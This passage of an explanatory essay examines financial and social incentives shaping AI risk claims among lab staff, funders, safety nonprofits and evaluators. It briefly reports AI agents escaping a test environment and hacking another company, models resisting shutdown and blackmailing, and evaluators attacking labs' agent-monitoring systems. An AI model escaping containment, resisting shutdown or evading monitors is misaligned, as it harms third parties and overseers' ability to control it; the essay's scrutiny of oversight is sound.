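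Staff now have somewhat better protection. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, that no non-disparagement clause would stop employees from raising safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish covered employees, or silence them by contract, for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The act counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than extinction. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

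The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lena qualifies, but an engineer on a product team who comes across the same evidence may not. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which deals with lawbreaking. The act also doesn't protect Lena if she goes to a newspaper, which the right-to-warn signatories wanted to be able to do as a last resort.

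### *Pacing the Frontier*

Two years after four OpenAI employees hid their names, hundreds of their colleagues signed a public letter about the same danger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and thezvi's commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a later count of 1,224. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) notes that Altman did not sign, although he said the same day that the industry might have to slow down.

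The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks it won so many signatures because it was restrained in this way, used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. People with very different beliefs could therefore sign it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in his comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

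Most signatories risked little by signing the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it and the company endorsed it, so an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss. A junior researcher whose team leader has signed may even find it harder to refuse. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) includes a supportive statement from OpenAI as well. Staff had circulated the letter before it was public, and the earliest signatories may not have known that their employers would back it. But even they asked only for tools to pace all frontier development at once, and such a slowdown would not put their own company behind its rivals.

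Signing was probably riskier at Meta, which declined to comment, and at Google, which said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. thezvi noticed that staff of SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, were conspicuously missing. A signature from one of them would have been stronger evidence of the signer's convictions than another from Anthropic.

Andrew Trask's rough count, quoted by thezvi, found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that is 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of each workforce. Anthropic's lead could reflect its endorsement, the kind of people it hires, or how hard the organisers canvassed there. The low percentages don't mean that everyone else disagreed, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and may not have asked the sales and office staff included in the workforce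 totals.

### Safety staff and product staff

Safety researchers have the clearest incentive to give high estimates of risk. If their employer decided that catastrophic risk was negligible, it would need fewer of them. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented on the letter that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development. His worry may well be justified, and it is also an argument for a larger safety team. But safety staff also have reason to be reassuring about their own lab's models, because an alarming account could lead people to ask what they have been doing. A pause spent on safety research would make them more important, while a permanent ban on frontier models would put many of them out of work along with their colleagues.

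A long halt would leave product staff with little to ship, and nobody would promote them for having warned of the danger. Researchers who make models more capable have mixed interests, because a high estimate of AI's power makes their work seem more important, but a halt would stop it. Leaders of both groups still signed the letter, including the chief scientists, OpenAI's chief research officer and Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding product. Their support is harder to explain as a bid for a bigger safety budget, but signing required so little of them that it shows only that they want the option of slowing down.

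Wanting colleagues' respect can push employees toward either side of the debate. At Anthropic, concern about catastrophic risk is respectable and probably helps a career. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, has written that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. People who already worried about AI may have chosen to work at Anthropic, but once enough of them work in one place, an employee who dismisses the danger risks losing colleagues' respect.

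That respect probably does not extend to someone who says that Anthropic should stop. The company told investors in its prospectus that its culture makes AI capability and safety "mutually reinforcing", The Straits Times reported. An employee who concludes that the two conflict and that capability work must end is telling friends that their work does harm and that their shares, including those they have promised to charity, ought to fall in value. It is much easier to argue, as Karnofsky has, for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics call that motivated reasoning. He could also be right that labs will adopt easy measures and ignore burdensome ones. His position at Anthropic gives him a reason to believe this, but also a good view of whether it is true. Even Gao, who described the race as deadly, did not ask OpenAI to leave it. He wrote that nobody was willing to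 stop alone and that everyone had to slow down together.

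## Philanthropic funders of AI safety work

Most donors to AI safety earn nothing from the work they fund, and they say they fund it because hardly anyone else would. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments move too slowly on AI and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither majority support nor a market. Safety research fits that description, because everyone would benefit if a lab prevented a global catastrophe, but the lab could charge only its own customers. Berger also expects regulators to hire some of the experts donors now pay.

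The donors also argue from the size of the possible harm. Berger said Coefficient took up AI about ten years ago as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". If a good charity saves one life for every $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. The same money would do more good in AI safety if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.0025 of a percentage point.

Longtermism counts future people as much as present ones, which lowers the threshold further because there could be vastly more future people. If extinction would prevent 99 future lives for every person now alive, the threshold falls to 0.000025 of a point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a donor who reasons this way can justify almost any project that might help. The threshold of 0.0025, which ignores future people, is also too small to measure. In its criticism of the 2023 pause letter, the DAIR Institute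 traced the letter to longtermism, but a donor who cares only about people alive today could fund the same work for the same reason.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The largest grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Tuna said in remarks published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that she had wanted a separate organisation whose research other donors could use too. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all its causes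 in 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory for people seeking grants, gives rough estimates for the main funders. The last column here adds each funder's ties to frontier labs.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Link to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Anthropic staff are likely future donors |
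| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Early investor in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million | Its donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Its co-founder, Eric Schmidt, was an early investor in Anthropic |

The figures are unreliable because some money appears in two rows and the estimate for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, just doubles its growth in the first half of the year. Even so, Coefficient accounts for more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion that all the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. The list omits FLI, the institute behind the 2023 pause letter, though FLI also makes grants. Most of FLI's endowment came from cryptocurrency that Ethereum co-founder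 Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021, so its budget doesn't depend on the value of an AI lab.

Anthropic's founders and staff could soon give far more than all these sums. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to about $40 billion, by Berger's reckoning. Much of it will probably go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But if Anthropic's seven founders spent 1 percent of their $112 billion pledge on AI safety each year, they would outspend Coefficient. KSL reported that Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund.

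Very few people decide where the money goes. A recruitment post from Coefficient's AI team, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, tells applicants they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The opinions of a few dozen people therefore affect who can afford to work on AI risk full time. This filtering can make one view common among professionals without changing anyone's mind.

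Coefficient also funds people who do not share its worries. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, has written that he is not very concerned about a violent AI takeover and on balance supports faster development, though he puts the chance that AI turns out badly for humans at 15 percent. Coefficient recently renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the first $22.7 million under October 2026.

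### Shares and marriages

Tallinn led Anthropic's first announced funding round, in May 2021. Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. A large share of the money for AI safety therefore comes from people and organisations that backed the same lab. Much of this overlap exists because people who already feared AI had an obvious reason to invest in a company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first grants in the field to 2015, six years before the round, so an Anthropic stake cannot have created the interest in AI safety. It could still have affected what the funders have supported since.

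Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit they have not named in 2025, which a spokesperson said was to avoid profiting personally. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put its upper limit at 0.8 percent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A 0.8 percent stake would have been worth $12 billion when Anthropic listed. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then have cost the nonprofit $1.2 billion, more than Coefficient had expected to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. The couple can no longer spend the gains on themselves, but the nonprofit will have less to give away if Anthropic does badly.

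Coefficient and Anthropic are also linked by marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient and later joined Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Anyone at Coefficient who recommended a grant to a group that wanted Anthropic shut down was proposing to fund an effort that threatened the livelihood of a co-founder's wife.

Berger also has a personal tie, which he disclosed in a footnote to his letter. His wife joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as a research manager in December 2025. MATS's *Financial Transparency* records about $15.5 million from Coefficient that year, but the payments arrived in July and September, before she started. Both organisations published the details, so readers can check them. The Anthropic stake is harder to check because the nonprofit that holds it has not been publicly named.

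Recusal rules would help here by keeping people with such ties out of the relevant decisions. Neither Moskovitz nor Berger mentioned any in the replies that Protos quotes. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to those reviewers, as Transformer noted. A reviewer that depends on their donations but owns no Anthropic shares might satisfy the rule, yet still have a strong reason to want its donors to be wealthy and well disposed toward it.

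### Does Anthropic's share price pay for its auditors?

In a September 2026 X post that drew nearly five million views, Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, accused this network of running a circular scheme. He argued that stories about AI doom raise the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, which help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient. By his account, those two organizations fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which produces more such stories, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models and reviews its safety reports, and METR then gives Anthropic suspiciously good reviews. Bass called on Congress to investigate. Protos repeated the charge without checking whether it was true.

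Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation", with no personal benefit, and Berger said they had not literally gone to Coefficient. Both statements can be true. Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but groups private companies into broad categories, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is among them. Where the shares are held matters less than Bass and his opponents seem to think, because a couple with several billion dollars in one charitable vehicle can afford to spend another down faster. A rise in Anthropic's value could therefore increase Coefficient's grants even if no shares were ever sold to pay for them. Still, most of the fortune behind Coefficient's giving so far came from Facebook.

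Coefficient's grant records show two awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Transformer has also reported on Karnofsky's marriage and on the worry that Anthropic's money will make safety groups think alike, which seems inconsistent with protecting a donor's investment. A donor could still influence a publication by deciding that it should exist. The claim that Transformer's articles raise Anthropic's share price is purely an inference.

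Bass's link from Coefficient to METR has less clear support in public funding records than the one to Tarbell. METR names many donors, including Longview and people who gave on SFF's recommendation, but neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. Coefficient's money could still have reached METR, because METR says it has many other supporters and large gifts often pass through intermediaries. For instance, Coefficient's money reached MATS through two other charities, so a list naming only those charities would not have shown the source. In his letter, Berger mentions METR as a good home for the kind of strategy research that some departing Coefficient staff did, and says Coefficient can support such work in some cases. One of those who left, Ajeya Cotra, now works at METR, and the two organisations have close personal links. METR's rules forbid gifts from lab employees.

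METR's reviews also aren't obviously soft. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026, six months before Bass's post. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes a later review as questioning the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreeing that the risk was low. Either a reviewer protecting a donor or an honest one who thought the risk was low might write that. Comparing METR's reviews of Anthropic with its reviews of labs in which its donors own nothing could be more informative.

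Coefficient's funding of Redwood Research, a safety lab, is a better-documented conflict of interest. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 and has recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate after its agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July. A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, its closest rival, and so help the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Funding from an Anthropic shareholder could therefore encourage unfair criticism of OpenAI as well as undue praise for Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this conflict affected the investigation, and OpenAI chose the investigators itself.

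Stan's argument in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) is more modest and more convincing than Bass's. She points out that the next wave of funding for independent scrutiny depends on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. This is a problem even if nobody conspires. Suppose an evaluator gets half its budget from people whose wealth is in Anthropic stock, and its report halves the share price. Even if those donors all admire the report, the evaluator loses a quarter of its budget if they cut their gifts in proportion to their losses.

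### Do the funders protect Anthropic from its opponents?

Holly Elmore, by contrast, accuses Open Philanthropy of serving an AI company's interests. She runs PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a halt to frontier AI development. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". Later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that the funder had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not considering a pause, and that she now knew it had done so "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

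Cost can't have been the obstacle, because PauseAI US planned to spend about $440,000 in 2026, less than 0.05% of what Coefficient expected to give to AI safety. Coefficient also supports some activism. In his letter, Berger boasts of early grants to campaigners for more housing, and of campaigns that pressed food companies to treat farm animals better. If Coefficient funds public pressure on meat producers but not on AI labs, it must think AI is different in some way. Elmore attributes the difference to Coefficient's donors owning shares in the labs.

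One commenter on Elmore's post offered a more ordinary explanation. People disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much useful safety work can happen inside labs, and how likely disaster is. A funder that is pessimistic about protests and optimistic about lab research would turn her down even if it never considered Anthropic's share price. Elmore answered that these judgements are themselves biased, because people in the movement want to keep their reputation with the industry and their access to it. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, and Elmore reports no private message or internal memo that reveals the funder's motive.

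Tallinn's funding is a problem for the simplest version of Elmore's argument. She says that SFF and FLI have funded PauseAI US. Tallinn funds SFF and was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits on AI, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches, all of which could make his shares less valuable. Owning lab shares therefore doesn't reliably stop a donor from paying people to oppose labs, though it might still deter a donor who was undecided.

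The test will become harder to pass as more of the money comes from Anthropic's staff. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Most such donors presumably think their employer should exist, or they would have left. People seldom give to groups that want to close their workplace, so those groups could miss out on this money even if no donor tried to suppress them.

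### Having been early, and FTX

Coefficient's staff also have a reputation to protect. They funded AI safety when other philanthropists found it strange, and Berger now says that those early bets "look quite prescient". His letter lists starting the field among Coefficient's greatest successes, alongside a malaria vaccine. If fears of catastrophe came to look silly, a decade of this funding would look like an expensive mistake. Berger's history counts slightly against the suspicion that reputation drives his views. He spent years on global health, at first doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought, and admits that people who expected rapid progress predicted better than he did. But he changed his mind while heading an organisation that had already funded AI safety.

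Coefficient could survive being wrong about AI risk better than most of its grantees could. It expects to give about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to causes other than AI, and says it moves funds to wherever an extra dollar does the most good. If AI proved harmless, its donors would be no poorer, but its AI grantmakers would need other work. The donors rely on those same grantmakers for advice on whether AI is harmless.

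The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 gave the same funders a reason to be wary of attention. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known supporters and largest donors, and is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. His foundation's Future Fund had promised grants to many groups in the movement. Some never received the money, and others faced demands to pay it back. Jeff Kaufman, a donor in the movement, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic staff would be safer, because even if the company failed, nobody would have stolen the money. Effective altruists in AI safety still largely depend on a single funder, although Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told the Associated Press that the movement had learned not to depend too heavily on one.

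FTX also makes any ties among effective altruists, foundations and technology shares look sinister, which helped Bass's post spread. Berger says the name "effective altruism" carries "a lot of baggage", although Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. A funder in that position may prefer a research institute run by a famous mathematician to protesters outside a lab. That preference could explain Elmore's rejection even if Anthropic played no part in it. The same caution might lead a grantmaker to state a lower risk in public than in private.

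On the whole, these funders have strong reasons to treat AI risk as important, because their standing and their advisers' jobs depend on it. It is much less clear whether they have reason to want the labs stopped. A halt could destroy the $12 billion in shares that Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit may hold. At $5,000 per life, that money would save 2.4 million people, but a halt would save more if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. A donor who believes the case for funding AI safety should therefore gladly give up the shares if a halt would work. Tallinn invested in the same company in the same year as Coefficient's donors, but only his fund pays people to campaign for a halt.

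## Safety nonprofits and their staff

A donor who lost interest in AI could give to malaria research instead, but the organisations that donors fund to work on AI risk could not switch causes as easily. Suppose Lena's classmate, who put catastrophic risk at 30 percent and went to work for a nonprofit, designs tests to detect models that hide their goals. If researchers established that models would never do this, his employer would lose its purpose, its donors would stop renewing their grants, and his expertise would be worth much less.

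Some charities survive after the problem they were founded to address is largely solved. After vaccines brought polio under control in the United States, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis turned to birth defects, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. METR, which tests what advanced models can do, could probably make a similar change, because companies and governments would want such measurements even if AI were safe. A group whose whole message is that AI will kill everyone would find it much harder to adapt.

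### Ng's list and the staff's reply

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by Andrew Ng in *The Batch*, lists incentives for what he calls fear mongering. Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs AI education and investment businesses. Some of the incentives he lists apply only to companies, but others could also affect nonprofits. Frightening claims attract attention easily and let people present themselves as saviours. Someone who persuades legislators to regulate AI could also profit by helping companies comply. Ng saw such a conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

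Ng also describes how sincere people could become more extreme. They begin with mild warnings, get praise or attention, and grow more alarmist, then feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. Ng says he has seen people start down this path, but he names nobody and gives no figures. He admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and says he prefers to argue about policies. Praise could also make people more extreme in dismissing the danger as science fiction, as Ng does.

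People at safety nonprofits often reply that they turned down much higher pay at labs, that they worried about AI before there was money in it, and that they would be delighted to be wrong.

The first reply is strong for anyone who had an offer from a lab. METR pays well. Its job advertisement *Head of People* offered $275,000 to $315,000. But labs also pay in shares, and someone who turned down $500,000 of Anthropic stock in early 2025 probably missed out on several million dollars. Giving up that much is good evidence against Andreessen's description of such people as paid to be doomers, but the reply doesn't apply to colleagues who never had a lab offer. The nonprofit may have been the best-paid job available to them.

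Worrying about AI risk before taking a job in the field also counts for something, because it shows that the job did not create the belief. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, when hardly anyone would pay for work on AI risk. But Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is growing about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so many of today's staff probably joined after the money arrived. A job may also keep people from revising a belief they held before they took it. If the evidence since university should have lowered Lena's classmate's estimate from 30 percent to 10 and he still says 30, his consistency will look like a strength even though it is an error.

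Safety staff may say they would be delighted to be wrong. Like anyone who wants to live, they have a reason to hope that the risk is small, which could push their estimates down. But they can also dread finding out that they have wasted their careers. An organisation's publications are more informative than its staff's stated hopes. METR's *Why donate?* lists among METR's achievements a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An organisation that only wanted AI to look powerful would have had little reason to advertise that result.

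### Advocates

MIRI and PauseAI want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. They need many people to be worried enough to demand it, which gives them a strong incentive to present the risk as high. MIRI would also find it hard to back down, since Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Staff at both groups don't depend on access to labs' unreleased models, and few can expect a lab to hire them, so they have little reason to soften their language to please the labs.

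Upward pressure can affect which evidence people pass on, even if everything they say is true. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, writes that the group rarely mentions evaluators any more. Instead, it tends to use a report about models resisting shutdown and Anthropic's results on blackmail by models. These findings are real, but someone who heard only about them would get a lopsided picture.

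A commenter on the article defended doing this deliberately, arguing that powerful people will later wish someone had pushed them to take AI seriously. The commenter therefore considered it more cooperative to share alarming information with them than to tell them that a particular model can't cause a catastrophe yet, but admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions. Withholding reassuring facts to push people to take AI seriously would be strategic speech, as defined earlier.

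Advocates can also lose support by being too alarming. A group that predicts disaster by a certain year will look foolish if it doesn't happen. Groups that want a broad coalition may also choose milder words. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, left out any explicit mention of a threat to human survival.

### Policy groups

Policy groups need legislators to trust them and keep taking their calls. One such group, Encode, helped sponsor California's SB 1047 and, after the governor vetoed it, the state's narrower transparency act. A legislator can more easily picture an attack on a power grid than the end of humanity, so a policy group has reason to stress that kind of attack and say little about extinction, whatever its staff believe. A lobbyist can defend the transparency act's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured without taking a position on extinction.

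Policy groups are therefore under pressure to overstate dangers that seem near and familiar, but probably to understate the risk of extinction. Their staff also get credit when a bill passes, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what a weak law would achieve.

Laws can create work for evaluators too, much as Ng suspected. Another commenter on the ControlAI adviser's article pointed out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires outside evaluations for systemic risks. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, so such rules could bring Apollo paying customers. METR takes no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. But it gets a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and it could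 lose that contract if European officials stopped worrying about the risk.

### Evaluators

METR and Redwood Research need access to labs and readers who trust their results. They could lose both by exaggerating a danger. Understating one would damage their reputation only if somebody found out, so the need for access probably pushes them toward understating dangers on the whole, at least in what they say about particular companies.

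Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the exercise. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, however, and METR stood by its conclusions.

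Leaving out weak, marginal claims is usually good practice, but if evaluators hold unflattering claims to a slightly higher standard than flattering ones, a report can become more favorable without containing a false sentence. A company's undisclosed withdrawal could distort the picture more. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results looked bad, the report would still have named only the same four companies.

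The ControlAI adviser makes a more serious charge: insiders at evaluation groups say they would lose access to models if they criticised AI companies publicly. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, and the adviser, who recommends ControlAI as a better use of donors' money, has a stake too. Criticism also doesn't always lead to lost access. METR reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access that October, though finding a security flaw is very different from telling a company to stop.

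According to the adviser, evaluators also avoid mentioning extinction, and a Google search of METR's website for the word found only two results. Counting one word is a crude test, since METR also says there that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. An evaluator might write "lose control" instead of "kill everyone" to avoid offending labs, or because the phrase more accurately describes what the evaluator's tests can measure.

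METR has also turned down credit for auditing AI models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and that nobody should call them audits. Correcting a flattering description makes sense for an organisation that depends on its reputation for accuracy.

### METR's rules on money

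METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. The tokens save METR money because it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could withdraw this support after a harsh report. METR could then buy tokens for public models at the normal price, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

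METR's rule on personal gifts has become much stricter. Barnes, its founder and chief executive, described the earlier rule in a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. METR then accepted the idea of donations from individual lab employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that frontier-lab employees make or direct. The rule includes donations they direct because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are legally the donors.

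In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its earlier rule would have let lab employees supply almost half of that, just before Anthropic's listing made many of them rich. A lab employee who provided even a tenth of METR's budget could have made METR nervous about giving that employee's lab a bad review.

The ban does not cover everyone with a stake in a lab. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder was an early investor in Anthropic, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund and its managers chose METR, the employee would arguably not have directed the gift. METR's main protection against this kind of influence is having many independent donors, including The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR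 has less to fear from offending any one donor if they share the cost more evenly.

### METR and Anthropic

Criticism of METR's closeness to AI labs grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to labs and said METR would be suitable. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR's staff included former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and named David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among its critics. Kevin Bass made his accusation about METR donors' Anthropic shares at about the same time.

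In response to criticism about money, METR says it takes none from labs or their employees. It acknowledges personal ties, however. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

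Readers can check some of METR's work. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and its updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone who suspects that METR softened its criticism can compare them. METR has also repeated its test of Anthropic's monitoring at a rival lab, OpenAI. In October it reported that one METR employee and one Redwood employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities there too. This is weak evidence that METR treats the two labs equally, because the systems and the teams differed.

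METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy that cover its relationships with labs, its funding, and access to unreleased models. Labs would be unlikely to share sensitive information without such rules, but the rules can also hide ties that outsiders might want to know about.

On 15 October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The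 new terms make it easier for METR to publish bad news, but they do not resolve that objection.

### Friends, beliefs and the next job

Bans on payments and gifts remove an evaluator's most direct financial reasons to please a lab, but they can't remove friendships. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR might have to recuse itself under the same standard. The Long Term Future Fund, another safety funder, faced this problem with its own draft policy, *Request for Feedback*. One commenter wanted fund members to disclose personal friendships with applicants and recuse themselves when an applicant was a close friend. Such a rule could disqualify many of the people who understand the work, because the field is so small.

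Evaluators are also friends with one another. Barnes has described herself as "socially very close with Redwood", and METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident together. Involving two organisations may have added expertise, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

Shared beliefs are even harder to regulate. Someone who has spent years among people worried about AI may overestimate catastrophic risk in general, yet trust Anthropic too much because its safety researchers have the same worries. Hiring evaluators from outside that circle would help, but they might not know where to look for problems. One critic of the ControlAI adviser's article therefore preferred to judge evaluators by their decisions rather than by their friends or former housemates. That is fairer to the evaluators, but outsiders rarely see the decisions that matter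 most, such as which criticism an evaluator left out of a report.

The prospect of a job at a lab could influence evaluators even if they own no lab shares. Suppose Lena's classmate is reviewing her lab and would like to work there next year, for several times his present salary. His employer could ask him to promise not to join a lab for two years after reviewing it, but that might drive away good applicants. He won't necessarily be lenient, because a lab may want to hire someone who can find serious flaws in its security, but it is less likely to want someone who has concluded that it should close.

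## Academic AI ethics critics

Many academics who study AI's effects on society think that Lena, at her lab, and her classmate, at his nonprofit, are both working on the wrong problem. In their view, extinction is a speculative danger, and talking about it makes the companies building AI look important and draws attention away from the people AI has already hurt. They agree on little else. Some think AI mostly fails to work as advertised, others that it works but will spread slowly, and others that nobody should be trying to build general systems.

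### Arrests in Detroit

Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is a sociologist who worked on Google's Ethical AI team before joining DAIR. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their p(doom), the probability that AI will kill us all, and the answers ran from zero to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy. They suspect that powerful people like these numbers because they can imagine themselves as heroes saving humanity while ignoring threats to actual people.

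Their examples of people harmed by AI come from Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition search of 49 million photos had matched his driving licence to footage of someone else's theft. In February 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after a facial recognition system linked her to a stolen car. The thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant, but Woodruff was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. Both Williams and Woodruff are Black, like most people known to have been falsely matched.

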